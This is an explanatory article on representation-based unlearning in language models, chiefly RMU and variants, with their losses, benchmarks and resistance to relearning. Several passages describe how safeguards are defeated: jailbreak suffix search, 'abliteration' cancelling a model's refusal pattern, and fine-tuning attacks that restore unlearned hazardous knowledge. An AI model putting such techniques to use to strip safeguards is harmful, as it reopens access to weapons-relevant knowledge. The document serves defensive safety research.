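# Representation-based unlearning in language models, and what it costs to make it resist relearning

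## The task: what must be forgotten, what must be kept, and who might undo it

Machine unlearning is the removal of chosen knowledge from a trained model. Interest in it began with privacy law, and early methods erased particular records or facts. More recent work on large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT) often aims to remove whole areas of knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

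Representation-based unlearning is one family of methods that scramble a model's internal activity on hazardous text while trying to leave it unchanged on all other text. The erasure is usually shallow, and a little further training tends to restore the knowledge. Researchers have built versions that are more resistant to relearning, but these tend to reduce the model's general ability, and it is not settled how much of that loss is avoidable.

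### Inside the model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Its *weights* are the billions of numbers that determine the prediction. Developers set most of them during pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict an enormous body of text. A fact is typically spread over many weights, so developers can't remove information about a virus by deleting a single entry.

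The weights are arranged in a stack of *layers*, often several dozen. Each layer receives a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for every token, uses its weights to compute a new vector, and passes that to the layer above. At the top, the model converts the last vector into a score for every token that could come next.

A token's *activation*, or representation, at a layer is the vector that the layer computes for it. Activations depend on the text, unlike the model's weights, which stay the same from one prompt to the next. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that activations encode what a model knows. Its unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), distorts the activations on hazardous text so that later layers can make little use of them.

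*Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller dataset. A program runs some text through the model and computes a loss, which measures how far the result is from the desired one. It then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A few hundred of these steps can change a model's behaviour a great deal, using a tiny fraction of the compute needed for pretraining. RMU is fine-tuning with an unusual loss, and a *relearning attack* is fine-tuning that brings the forgotten knowledge back.

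### Unlearning is not refusal

The usual safeguard against misuse is to train a model to decline harmful requests. The knowledge stays in the weights, and a user who finds the right prompt (a jailbreak) can still get at it. Li and colleagues asked Yi-34B, a chat model, a hazardous biology question, and it refused to answer. They then used a program to search for a string of odd characters to add to the question, and the model answered within 50 steps. A copy that had gone through RMU still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps of the same search. This suggests that RMU resists such attacks better than refusal training does, though they tried only one question from biology and one from cybersecurity.

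Anyone who holds a model's weights can get past its refusals without a clever prompt. One method, "abliteration", finds the pattern by which the model recognises requests to refuse and cancels it. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, scored Meta's Llama 3.1 8B at 97 out of 100 for refusing to help with terrorist plots, and an abliterated copy at about 3.

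Unlearning is supposed to leave nothing behind for a jailbreak to reach. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave this an exact meaning. Take the question whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The information is gone if the weights after unlearning would have been no different, apart from chance variation in training, had the true answer been 1949 and not 1948. In symbols, with $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the trained weights and $U$ for the unlearning procedure,

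$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Anything short of this is hiding. Deeb and Roger grant that hiding might be enough for safety if the information were hard enough to reach, but they point out that people tend to overestimate how hard it is.

Some unlearning methods do not change the weights. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, includes methods that corrupt the input or edit activations while the model runs. These methods preserve general ability but may leave the underlying knowledge intact, and anyone running the model on their own machine could omit them.

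### The forget set and the retain set

An unlearning method needs a *forget set* of text representing the knowledge to remove and a *retain set* of text representing everything to keep. Li and colleagues built their biology forget set from the research papers their test questions drew on. For cybersecurity, they searched the code-sharing site GitHub by keyword, had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for offensive hacking content, and kept those rated 9 or higher. They deliberately left the test questions out of the training. The hope is that a sample of hazardous text will be enough to unlearn the whole subject.

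Li and colleagues first collected harmless text from nearby fields, such as general biology papers, for the retain set. RMU worked better with Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, because text too close to the forget set risked teaching the hazardous material again. However, this means that nothing in the training distinguishes dangerous virology from introductory virology.

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, therefore split the material to keep into adjacent text, from the same field as the forget set, and generic text. They measured how sensitive the model's loss on each kind of text was to each weight, before and after unlearning. When they applied RMU to Llama-3.1-8B, this sensitivity shifted by 7.05% on the forget set, 6.04% on adjacent text and 0.24% on generic text. Checking only the generic text would have made the unlearning look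 almost perfectly targeted.

### Two multiple-choice tests

Most of this literature tests whether the knowledge is gone with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li and colleagues published alongside RMU. It has 3,668 four-choice questions, of which 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Publishing questions about actual weapons-making would be hazardous, so the experts who wrote WMDP asked about precursors to the dangerous knowledge, closely related topics and components of it.

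The proxy seems reasonable. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and the chat model Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. A model that scores badly on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score doesn't show that a model could help, because it may be unable to combine the facts it knows. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn the chemistry, since they doubted that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

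The floor is 25% because of how the test is scored. The model is given a question with options A to D, and the testing program counts whichever of those four letters the model scores highest as the next token as its answer. The model therefore always answers, and a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. A model that picks A every time also gets about 25%, provided the right answers are evenly spread. Nineteen times in twenty, pure guessing scores roughly 22.6% to 27.4% on the 1,273 biology questions and roughly 21% to 29% on the 408 chemistry questions.

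A model can score at chance on a multiple-choice test and still know some of the answers. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) describes a seven-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla that beat chance on general-knowledge questions only when it was scored on the text of the answers rather than their letters. It failed even a synthetic test that only required picking the letter next to a given token. So a fall to 25% on WMDP could mean that the model has lost the ability to answer with letters.

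The standard test of what must be kept is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced it as a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Students collected the questions from free online sources, such as practice papers for the US medical licensing exam. Each question also has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

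The average MMLU score can hide large drops in individual subjects. After RMU, Zephyr-7B's overall score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but its virology score fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about what guessing would give. MMLU also doesn't show whether a model can still hold a conversation. When Li and colleagues applied LLMU, an older unlearning method, to the same model, it still scored 44.7% on MMLU, but its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 7.33 to 1.00.

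### Who might undo it

How much protection unlearning provides depends on what an attacker can access. Suppose first that a company keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access to the model, so that users send and receive text. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model through the same service, and a customer could use this to put hazardous knowledge back. The company can counter this by running the unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning, just before the model goes into use. Li and colleagues designed RMU for this situation. The company can also give vetted virologists or security staff access to the original model. Li and colleagues said that their work did not solve relearning in models whose weights are public.

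Once a developer publishes a model's weights, attackers can work on its safeguards after the developer has lost the ability to change the released copies. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can switch off any filter outside the model, nobody can monitor how they use the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Users can also alter the weights to remove a safeguard, which is known as a *tampering attack*. Relearning attacks are one form of tampering attack.

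*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who may change the weights in any way but has a limited computing budget, for example 500 steps of fine-tuning. It excludes anyone who could afford a significant fraction of the cost of pretraining, because they could train an unprotected model from scratch. Whether a safeguard holds depends heavily on the budget chosen. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make the attack a serious nuisance. They note that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Attackers might find it harder to get suitable training text than to pay for the computing, but nobody has established this.

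Open weights matter more here now that the models are no longer weak. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that on 3 December the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier. Casper and colleagues had used estimates of six to twelve months. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra reports that her team tested several open-weight models, found them about as capable as frontier models, and could remove their safeguards at trivial cost. Those safeguards were refusals, so the result does not show that unlearning would be as easy to remove. Guerra also cautions that getting information out of a model is one small step in the long process of carrying out an attack.

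Developers rarely check what a determined user could do with their open-weight models. OpenAI did in August 2025, when it fine-tuned its open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and published the results in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models and found that only one met all four of their main proposals for testing such models.

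Keeping every capable model closed would remove the problem, but many people do not want that. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that more than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The companies argued that defenders need strong models they can inspect and adapt.

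### How to score a method

Researchers judge an unlearning method by three numbers. *Pre-attack accuracy* is the unlearned model's score, before an attack, on the material it was meant to forget, usually a part of WMDP. *Post-attack accuracy* is its score on the same questions after an attack. *Retained capability* is its score on what it should have kept, usually measured with MMLU. Lower is better for the first two, down to 25%.

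How informative post-attack accuracy is depends on the attack used. Tamirisa and colleagues averaged over up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, while Deeb and Roger tried several learning rates (the size of each training step) and kept the most successful. A real attacker would also keep the best result, so the maximum accuracy is a better guide to risk than the average, which makes the defence look stronger than it is whenever some of the attacks are weak.

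It is tempting to subtract pre-attack from post-attack accuracy and call the difference the damage. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) warns that this difference is hard to interpret when methods start from different pre-attack scores. A fairer measure is the *gap closed*, the share of the lost accuracy that the attack restores:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{A_{\text{post}} - A_{\text{pre}}}{A_{\text{orig}} - A_{\text{pre}}}$$

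Here $A_{\text{orig}}$ is the accuracy before any unlearning. Suppose a model falls from 60% to 30% through unlearning and returns to 45% after an attack. The attack has restored 15 of the 30 lost points, so it has closed half the gap. Now take a timid method that lowers the score only to 50%, after which an attack brings it all the way back to 60%. The simple difference is smaller, at 10 points, yet the attack has undone everything. In a table of invented figures:

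| Model | Pre-attack | Post-attack | Gap closed | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong unlearning | 30% | 45% | 50% | 58% |
| Timid unlearning | 50% | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| Weights replaced by noise | 25% | 25% | 0% | 25% |

The ratio becomes erratic when unlearning has removed very little, because the denominator is then close to zero. It also differs from the "recovery rate" of Deeb and Roger, who divide the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model stayed at 60% after retraining, the strong method in the table would have a recovery rate of 75%. Even a model that was still guessing at random after the attack would have a recovery rate of 42%.

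The last row of the table follows a point that Tamirisa and colleagues make. If a developer overwrote all of a model's weights with random numbers, the model would choose answers arbitrarily and score about 25% on WMDP. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning could not restore what the model learned in pretraining, so its score would stay at about 25% after an attack. This would be an ideal safeguard if judged only by WMDP accuracy before and after the attack, but the model would also be guessing on the history and algebra questions in MMLU. No developer would release a model this damaged, but partial damage is plausible. If a model stays near 25% on WMDP after an attack and has also lost ten points on MMLU, the low WMDP score may come from durable forgetting or from a general decline in the model's ability to answer questions.

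## How RMU scrambles activations, step by step

Overwriting a model's weights with noise destroys all of its knowledge, including the hazardous part. RMU aims to cause the same kind of breakdown only on hazardous text. Most later work on removing hazardous knowledge either builds on RMU or tries to outperform it. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) lists it among the most widely used unlearning methods.

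### The first version, CUT

Li and colleagues first published Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT), a method with a more specific aim. AI Safety Newsletter's *Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs* describes CUT as retraining a model to behave like a novice in dangerous subjects.

To do this, Li and colleagues looked for a direction among the model's activations that stood for not knowing a subject. They took a keyword such as "bioterrorism" and ran two prompts through the model, one telling it that it was a novice at bioterrorism and one telling it that it was an expert. They then subtracted the second activation from the first:

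$$h = M_{\text{frozen}}(\text{novice prompt}) - M_{\text{frozen}}(\text{expert prompt})$$

$M_{\text{frozen}}$ gives the original model's activation at a chosen layer. Fine-tuning then pushed the activations on hazardous text away from their original positions by $c \cdot h$, where $h$ is a direction and $c$ is a multiplier that Li and colleagues set to 50. They had one direction for each keyword and picked one at random for each batch of text.

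The novice direction turned out to be unnecessary, so Li and colleagues replaced it with a single random vector and renamed the method from CUT to RMU. According to a copy of the project's notes on Ecosyste.ms, they made the change on 23 April 2024, and the new method is simpler and performs similarly. CUT had lowered Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP's biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, and RMU lowered it from 63.7% to 31.2%. The starting scores differ because Li and colleagues revised the test in between, dropping nearly 500 questions.

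If a meaningless direction works about as well as a meaningful one, CUT was probably just disrupting the model's processing rather than turning the model into a novice.

### The target and the two losses

RMU uses two copies of the same model. It fine-tunes the *updated* copy and keeps the *frozen* copy unchanged as a reference.

Before training starts, the developer picks a layer, $\ell$, whose activations RMU will scramble. In Zephyr-7B this is layer 7 of 32. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each entry in an activation vector (4,096 entries in Zephyr-7B), then rescales the resulting vector to length 1 to get $u$. It keeps the same $u$ throughout training so that the activations have a single point to move toward. Multiplying $u$ by a fixed number $c$ gives the target, $c \cdot u$.

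The *forget loss* measures how far the updated model's activations on hazardous text are from this target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \left\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,u \right\|^2\right]$$

For each token $t$ in a passage $x$ from the forget set, RMU subtracts the target from the activation at layer $\ell$ and squares the length of the difference. It then averages over the passage's $|x|$ tokens and over passages.

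The *retain loss* has the same form, but it uses text from the retain set, and the target for each token is the activation that the frozen model gives it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \left\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t) \right\|^2\right]$$

This loss is zero at the start, when the two copies are identical, and it grows as the updated model's activations on harmless text drift. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two:

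$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how heavily training penalizes drift on harmless text. Neither loss involves the words the model produces, so RMU never trains the model to give wrong answers or to refuse. The gibberish the model produces on hazardous questions is a side effect of the scrambling.

The vector $u$ is less random than it sounds. None of its entries is negative, so every possible $u$ points into the same corner of the space. One way to see this is to compare it with the vector whose entries are all 1. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In high dimensions, the cosine between $u$ and the all-ones vector is almost always close to

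$$\frac{1/2}{\sqrt{1/3}} \approx 0.87,$$

where 1/2 is the average of a random number between 0 and 1, and 1/3 is the average of its square. This is an angle of about 30 degrees. Two separate draws of $u$ have a cosine of about 0.75 with each other, whereas two directions drawn evenly from the whole space would be almost perpendicular. A developer who redraws $u$ therefore gets much the same target again, and an attacker who knows the recipe could guess the direction fairly well without ever seeing $u$.

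### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose that activations had only two entries, that $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, and that $c = 10$. The target is then $(6, 8)$. A token in a virology paper has the activation $(3, 4)$, so its forget loss is

$$(3-6)^2 + (4-8)^2 = 9 + 16 = 25.$$

If training moves the activation halfway to the target, to $(4.5, 6)$, the loss falls to 6.25.

Suppose a token in a Wikipedia article about a football club has the activation $(2, 1)$ in the frozen model and $(2.1, 1)$ in the updated model. The drift of 0.1 gives a retain loss of $0.1^2 = 0.01$. RMU multiplies this loss by $\alpha$, which is 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, so the drift adds 12 to the total loss. That is about half of the $5^2 = 25$ added by the hazardous token, whose activation is still 5 away from its target.

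It follows that RMU can't succeed by changing the model in the same way for all text. Suppose that some change to the weights moved both tokens by the same distance $d$, with the hazardous token going straight toward its target. The total loss would be

$$(5-d)^2 + 1200\,d^2,$$

which is smallest at $d = 5/1201$, or about 0.004. The loss would have fallen only from 25 to 24.98. To make real progress, training has to find changes that move activations a long way on hazardous text and hardly at all elsewhere. The updated layers in effect learn to detect hazardous text and to scramble the activations when they find it. The detector's mistakes fall on whatever most resembles the forget set, which is why introductory virology suffers along with the dangerous kind.

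### The training loop

Li and colleagues unlearned biology and cybersecurity together by alternating between them. One update to the weights uses biology papers and Wikitext, and the next uses hacking material and Wikitext.

Each update changes only layer $\ell$ and the two layers below it. Within those layers, Li and colleagues trained only the MLPs, which process each token's vector separately, because they think a model encodes its knowledge there. Neither loss depends on the layers above $\ell$, so the program doesn't need to run them during training. This saves enough memory to make unlearning practical on a model with 34 billion weights.

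RMU training takes only a few hundred updates. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, repeated RMU on Zephyr-7B with $c = 6.5$ and 500 updates. Each update used four passages, cut to at most 512 tokens for biology and 768 for cybersecurity. If the updates were split evenly between the two subjects, the model trained on at most about 1.3 million tokens of hazardous text, a tiny amount compared with its pretraining data. Li and colleagues measured the size of the activations during their own training and found that it rose after about 200 steps.

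### Why the later layers fail

A model doesn't recover from a strange vector at layer 7, although it has two dozen more layers in which it could in principle do so. Li and colleagues attribute this to the vector's size. Their experiments suggested that later layers have trouble processing very large activations from an early layer.

They did not work out the mechanism in detail, but the design of these models suggests one. Zephyr-7B, like most current language models, rescales each vector to a standard size before a layer processes it. Suppose that two tokens have the activations $(3, 4)$ and $(4, 3)$. Rescaled to length 1, they become $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$, which are 0.28 apart, so a later layer can easily distinguish them. Adding the large vector $(60, 80)$ to both gives $(63, 84)$ and $(64, 83)$, which are only 0.013 apart after rescaling. The difference between the tokens has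 shrunk to about a twentieth of its former size, and the later layers never learned to use differences that small.

The layer's early position probably matters too. Dang and colleagues added the same noise at different depths of three unmodified models (Zephyr-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B) and measured how much it changed the output of the layer above, relative to the size of that output. The relative change was larger when the noise was added at early layers than at late ones.

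Size can't be the whole story for RMU, however, because the method also makes activations alike. Shkabrii and colleagues show this by splitting the forget loss in two. Write $z_1, \dots, z_m$ for the activations of $m$ hazardous tokens and $\bar{z}$ for their average. Then

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\|z_j - c\,u\|^2 \;=\; \|\bar{z} - c\,u\|^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\|z_j - \bar{z}\|^2.$$

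The first term on the right is the squared distance from the average activation to the target, and the second is the spread of the activations around their average. In the two-dimensional example, with the target still at $(6, 8)$, two hazardous tokens with activations at $(3, 4)$ and $(9, 4)$ each have a loss of 25. Their average is $(6, 4)$, which contributes 16, and their spread contributes the other 9. To bring the loss to zero, training has to move the average to the target and collapse all the activations onto that point.

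Shkabrii and colleagues illustrate the consequence with an invented author whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer. If every token about the family has the same activation at layer $\ell$, the later layers receive the same input for both parents, so they must give the same answer for both, regardless of what their weights store.

They also tested whether this collapse makes RMU imprecise. They taught a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, the occupation and university major of 1,024 fictitious people, then tried to remove the occupations of 256 of them while keeping their majors. RMU brought accuracy on the occupations close to chance, but accuracy on the majors also fell, from 99% to 19%, where chance is 12.5%. Tuning the layer and the other settings did not close the gap. Their own method, PINT, kept the majors at 97%. It only requires that the activations contain no information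 about the next token, without forcing them to be identical. The facts were artificial and the model was small, but the retain set contained the exact facts RMU was supposed to keep, which made the test easier in that respect than unlearning virology with Wikitext as the retain set.

It's not clear how much of RMU's effect comes from size and how much from collapse. CUT is some evidence for size, because it lowered WMDP scores about as far as RMU without sending all activations to one point. It shifted activations by an offset from where they started, which preserved the differences between tokens. But the two methods also used different settings and were tested on different versions of the test, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

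Dang and colleagues approached the question through the model's output. They assumed that RMU has worked almost perfectly, so that each hazardous token's activation is the target plus a small random error $\epsilon$. If $g$ stands for all the layers above $\ell$, and $W$ for the final step that turns a vector into a score for each possible next token, the scores are approximately

$$W\left(g(c\,u) + J\,\epsilon\right),$$

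where the matrix $J$ describes how $g$ responds to small changes in its input. The first part, $W g(c\,u)$, is the same for every hazardous prompt. Only the error term varies, so the model chooses its next word by adding noise to a fixed set of scores. Dang and colleagues predicted that such a model would be less confident, and they checked this on the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP. They had each model generate 30 tokens per question and recorded the highest score at each step. These scores were lower, and clustered more tightly, in the RMU model than in the original.

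That fits the theory, which assumes that $\epsilon$ is pure noise. In a real model, though, the leftover error could still depend systematically on the prompt. It would then carry information that the later layers can't use but might learn to use with further training.

### How well it works

Li and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B and Mistral's larger Mixtral-8x7B. On Zephyr-7B they also tried three older methods. LLMU trains the model to make hazardous text less likely. SCRUB trains a copy of the model so that its outputs differ from the original's on the forget set and match them on the retain set. SSD finds weights that matter more to the forget set than to the retain set, and shrinks them. All scores are percentages.

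| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 |
| Zephyr-7B with RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 |
| Zephyr-7B with LLMU | 59.5 | 39.5 | 44.7 |
| Zephyr-7B with SCRUB | 43.8 | 39.3 | 51.2 |
| Zephyr-7B with SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 | 49.7 | 72.6 |
| Yi-34B with RMU | 30.7 | 29.0 | 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 | 52.0 | 68.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B with RMU | 34.0 | 30.8 | 67.1 |

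RMU removed 84% of Zephyr-7B's above-chance accuracy in biology and 83% in cybersecurity, while lowering its MMLU score by one point. The larger models lost between one and two points on MMLU. Zephyr-7B's conversation score on MT-Bench fell slightly, from 7.33 to 7.10.

The older methods did much worse than RMU. SCRUB lowered the biology score by about 20 points but also lowered MMLU by 7, while SSD lowered biology by less than 14 points and MMLU by more than 17. LLMU barely reduced the hazardous knowledge and still lowered MMLU by 13 points. The comparison probably favors RMU somewhat, because SCRUB and SSD came from work on image classifiers and Li and colleagues had to adapt them to language. They also note that SCRUB is known to perform poorly without most of the training examples that taught the unwanted knowledge, and those aren't available when unlearning a whole subject from a sample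 of papers. Even so, a gap this wide is hard to explain by tuning.

After RMU, the models still do slightly better than guessing. Guessing would rarely score above 27.4% on the biology questions, so a score of 31.2% suggests that some knowledge remains. A few of the questions may also be answerable from general knowledge or from the wording of the options.

Dang and colleagues replicated the main result when they reran RMU on Zephyr-7B, getting 28.8% on both halves of WMDP and 56.8% on MMLU. They copied the figures for the older methods from Li and colleagues, so their work doesn't independently confirm how poorly those methods perform. Several later variants change the target or the layer and get lower WMDP scores.

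Li and colleagues also tried RMU on academic subjects, using openly licensed textbooks as the forget set. Zephyr-7B's score on the MMLU questions in the forgotten subject fell from 38.8% to 27.0% for physics, from 56.7% to 27.8% for law and from 60.2% to 27.3% for economics. So the method doesn't depend on anything specific to weapons or hacking. General performance dropped more here, with the overall MMLU score falling from 58.6% to 57.1% after forgetting physics, 54.5% after law and 55.0% after economics. Some of that drop is intended, because the forgotten subjects are part of MMLU, but scores in neighbouring subjects such as jurisprudence fell too.

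### Whether the knowledge is gone

A model can score near chance while its activations still contain the right answers. To look for this, Li and colleagues used *linear probes*. A linear probe is a simple classifier that scores each answer using a weighted sum of the entries in one layer's activation. They trained probes on half of the WMDP questions in biology and cybersecurity, tested them on the other half, and repeated this for every layer. A probe should be able to detect a right answer that the unlearned model computes internally but doesn't output, but the probes did only slightly better than guessing.

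Li and colleagues took this as evidence that RMU does more than mask the knowledge superficially. The result does count against the possibility that the model computes the answer as before and suppresses it just before the output. But a linear probe can find only information encoded in a simple way. The biology probes were also trained on only about 640 questions, while each activation has thousands of entries, so a probe could easily have missed a faint signal.

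A more basic problem is that the probes examine activations, whereas the knowledge is in the weights. RMU leaves every weight above layer $\ell$ unchanged, and in Zephyr-7B those layers make up about three-quarters of the network. They still encode whatever facts they encoded before unlearning. The probes fail on those layers because the scrambled input from below no longer brings the facts out. RMU therefore falls well short of Deeb and Roger's standard, which requires that the weights themselves reveal nothing about the answer.

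Activations may still contain some information about forgotten text after RMU. Shkabrii and colleagues trained a different kind of probe to predict the next token of a text from the model's activations. They trained it only on retain-set text, as an attacker without the forgotten data might, and then applied it to forgotten facts about fictitious authors. At the layer where the probe worked best, it recovered more of the forgotten tokens from the RMU model than from the PINT model.

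RMU's resistance to the automated jailbreak search is open to a similar doubt. The search program chooses which tokens to try by computing how swapping each token of the prompt for another would change the model's output. Dang and colleagues point out that if the activation at layer $\ell$ is close to $c \cdot u$ regardless of the prompt, swapping tokens changes almost nothing in later layers. The computed effects are then close to zero and can't guide the search. This explains RMU's robustness, as they argue, but it also means that the search could fail even if a successful prompt existed. An attack that did not rely on these computed effects might do better.

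The probes and the jailbreak search left the model's weights unchanged. When Li and colleagues changed the weights by fine-tuning an unlearned model on cybersecurity text, the lost performance came back.

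## Choosing the target, strength and layer: variants of the method

A developer using RMU chooses three main settings: the direction in which to move hazardous activations, how far to move them, and the layer at which to do it. Li and colleagues found workable values by trial. Later researchers varied each setting, mostly to lower WMDP scores further or to protect general ability. Of the methods below, only RepNoise was designed to withstand the kind of retraining that reversed RMU's effects.

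In the formulas, $z$ is the activation of a hazardous token in the model being trained, and $z_0$ is the same token's activation in the frozen original. Unless noted otherwise, each method adds a retain loss like RMU's.

### Strength and layer

RMU's target has a fixed length, $c$. Dang and colleagues set $c$ to 6.5 and tried RMU on Zephyr-7B at each layer from 3 to 31. It worked at layers 3 to 10 and failed from layer 11 upward. In the early layers, activations on hazardous text started out shorter than 6.5 and grew toward that length during training. In the later layers, they were already longer than 6.5 and hardly changed, so the forget loss did not converge.

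This is likely because each layer in these models adds its output to the vector it receives, so activations get longer with depth. To reach a short target late in the network, the few layers being trained would have to cancel most of what earlier layers had added, which is much harder than adding a long vector.

*Adaptive RMU*, which Dang and colleagues proposed as a remedy, scales the target to the length of the original activation:

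$$\left\| z - \beta\,\|z_0\|\,u \right\|^2$$

For example, with $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $\beta = 5$, an early-layer activation of $(4, 3)$ has length 5, so its target is $(15, 20)$, with length 25. A later-layer activation of $(40, 30)$ has length 50, so its target is $(150, 200)$, with length 250. A fixed $c$ of 10 would give a target twice as long as the first activation but only a fifth as long as the second.

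The change helped most in the later layers, where RMU had failed. Adaptive RMU lowered accuracy by a further 15.6% in biology and 9.6% in cybersecurity when averaged over layers 11 to 31, compared with 13.1% and 3.6% over layers 3 to 10. Developers still have to tune $\beta$ by hand, but no longer need to search for $c$ separately at every layer.

Adaptive RMU's benefit is doubtful at a layer where RMU already works. At layer 7, it scored 23.7% in biology against RMU's 28.8%, but its MMLU score was also lower, at 55.0% against 56.8%. Raising $c$ in ordinary RMU has the same two effects, so Adaptive RMU may simply have used a larger effective $c$. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods at settings that gave nearly equal MMLU scores, and Adaptive RMU had no advantage on WMDP.

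The same experiments revealed a cost of strong targets that neither benchmark shows. Dang and colleagues took MMLU questions and replaced one wrong answer in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a common term in the forget set. This should make a question no harder, and the original Zephyr-7B did slightly better on the altered version. The unlearned models did much worse. (RSV is a variant with a different target, described below, and the WMDP column averages biology and cybersecurity.)

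| Model | WMDP | MMLU | MMLU with "SARS-CoV-2" inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 54.4% | 58.4% | 59.8% |
| RMU | 28.2% | 56.8% | 47.3% |
| Adaptive RMU | 28.6% | 56.7% | 43.3% |
| RSV | 28.4% | 56.6% | 48.8% |

A single word from the forget set can apparently trigger some of the scrambling. Accuracy on the altered questions fell further as $c$ or $\beta$ rose. Later layers need larger values of both, which is a reason to unlearn at an early layer even though Adaptive RMU makes later ones possible. Dang and colleagues repaired much of the damage by adding a little random noise to the activations that the retain loss is meant to preserve. This raised RMU's score on the altered questions to 52.3% and Adaptive RMU's to 56.6%, but the models then relearned the forgotten material faster.

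Settings that suit Zephyr-7B may not suit another model. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) tried RMU on four models with seven or eight billion parameters. They combined forgetting and MMLU accuracy into one score, where higher is better. RMU raised the score from 0.28 to 0.40 on Mistral-7B, but by no more than 0.01 on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo3-7B. Adaptive RMU did little better on those three, and it scored 0.00 on Mistral-7B, which suggests that model's MMLU accuracy was at or below chance.

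Atil and colleagues then replaced RMU's squared distances with angles and let the training process adjust $\alpha$, the weight on the retain loss. Their version did best on three of the models and scored 0.00 on Llama. Some of these runs might have worked with better tuning. But Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) also had trouble with Qwen2.5-7B in *Beyond forgetting*, where pushing the model's activations in a random direction lowered its WMDP score only from 64.4% to 58.8%.

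### The target

RMU sends every hazardous activation to the same point. The *random steering vector* (RSV) instead shifts each one from where it started:

$$\left\| z - (z_0 + c\,\epsilon) \right\|^2$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a random vector of length 1. If training reached this target exactly, all the differences between tokens' activations would remain, and anyone who knew $c\,\epsilon$ could subtract it to recover the original activations. Yet RSV lowers the WMDP score about as far as RMU does in the same experiment and on the same model. The earlier comparison of CUT with RMU didn't settle whether activations need to collapse onto one point for the score to fall, but the RSV result is better evidence that they don't.

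The random direction must stay the same throughout training. When Dang and colleagues drew a new one at every step, WMDP fell only to 53.1%, against 26.5% with a fixed direction. The algebra shows why. If the draws average out to zero, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\| z - (z_0 + c\,\epsilon) \|^2 = \| z - z_0 \|^2 + c^2,$$

which is smallest when $z = z_0$. The best response to a target that keeps moving is to leave the activations alone.

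*Representation rerouting* does without a target point. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, developed it to stop chat models from producing harmful answers, however a user phrases the request. Its loss is the cosine of the angle between the new activation and the original:

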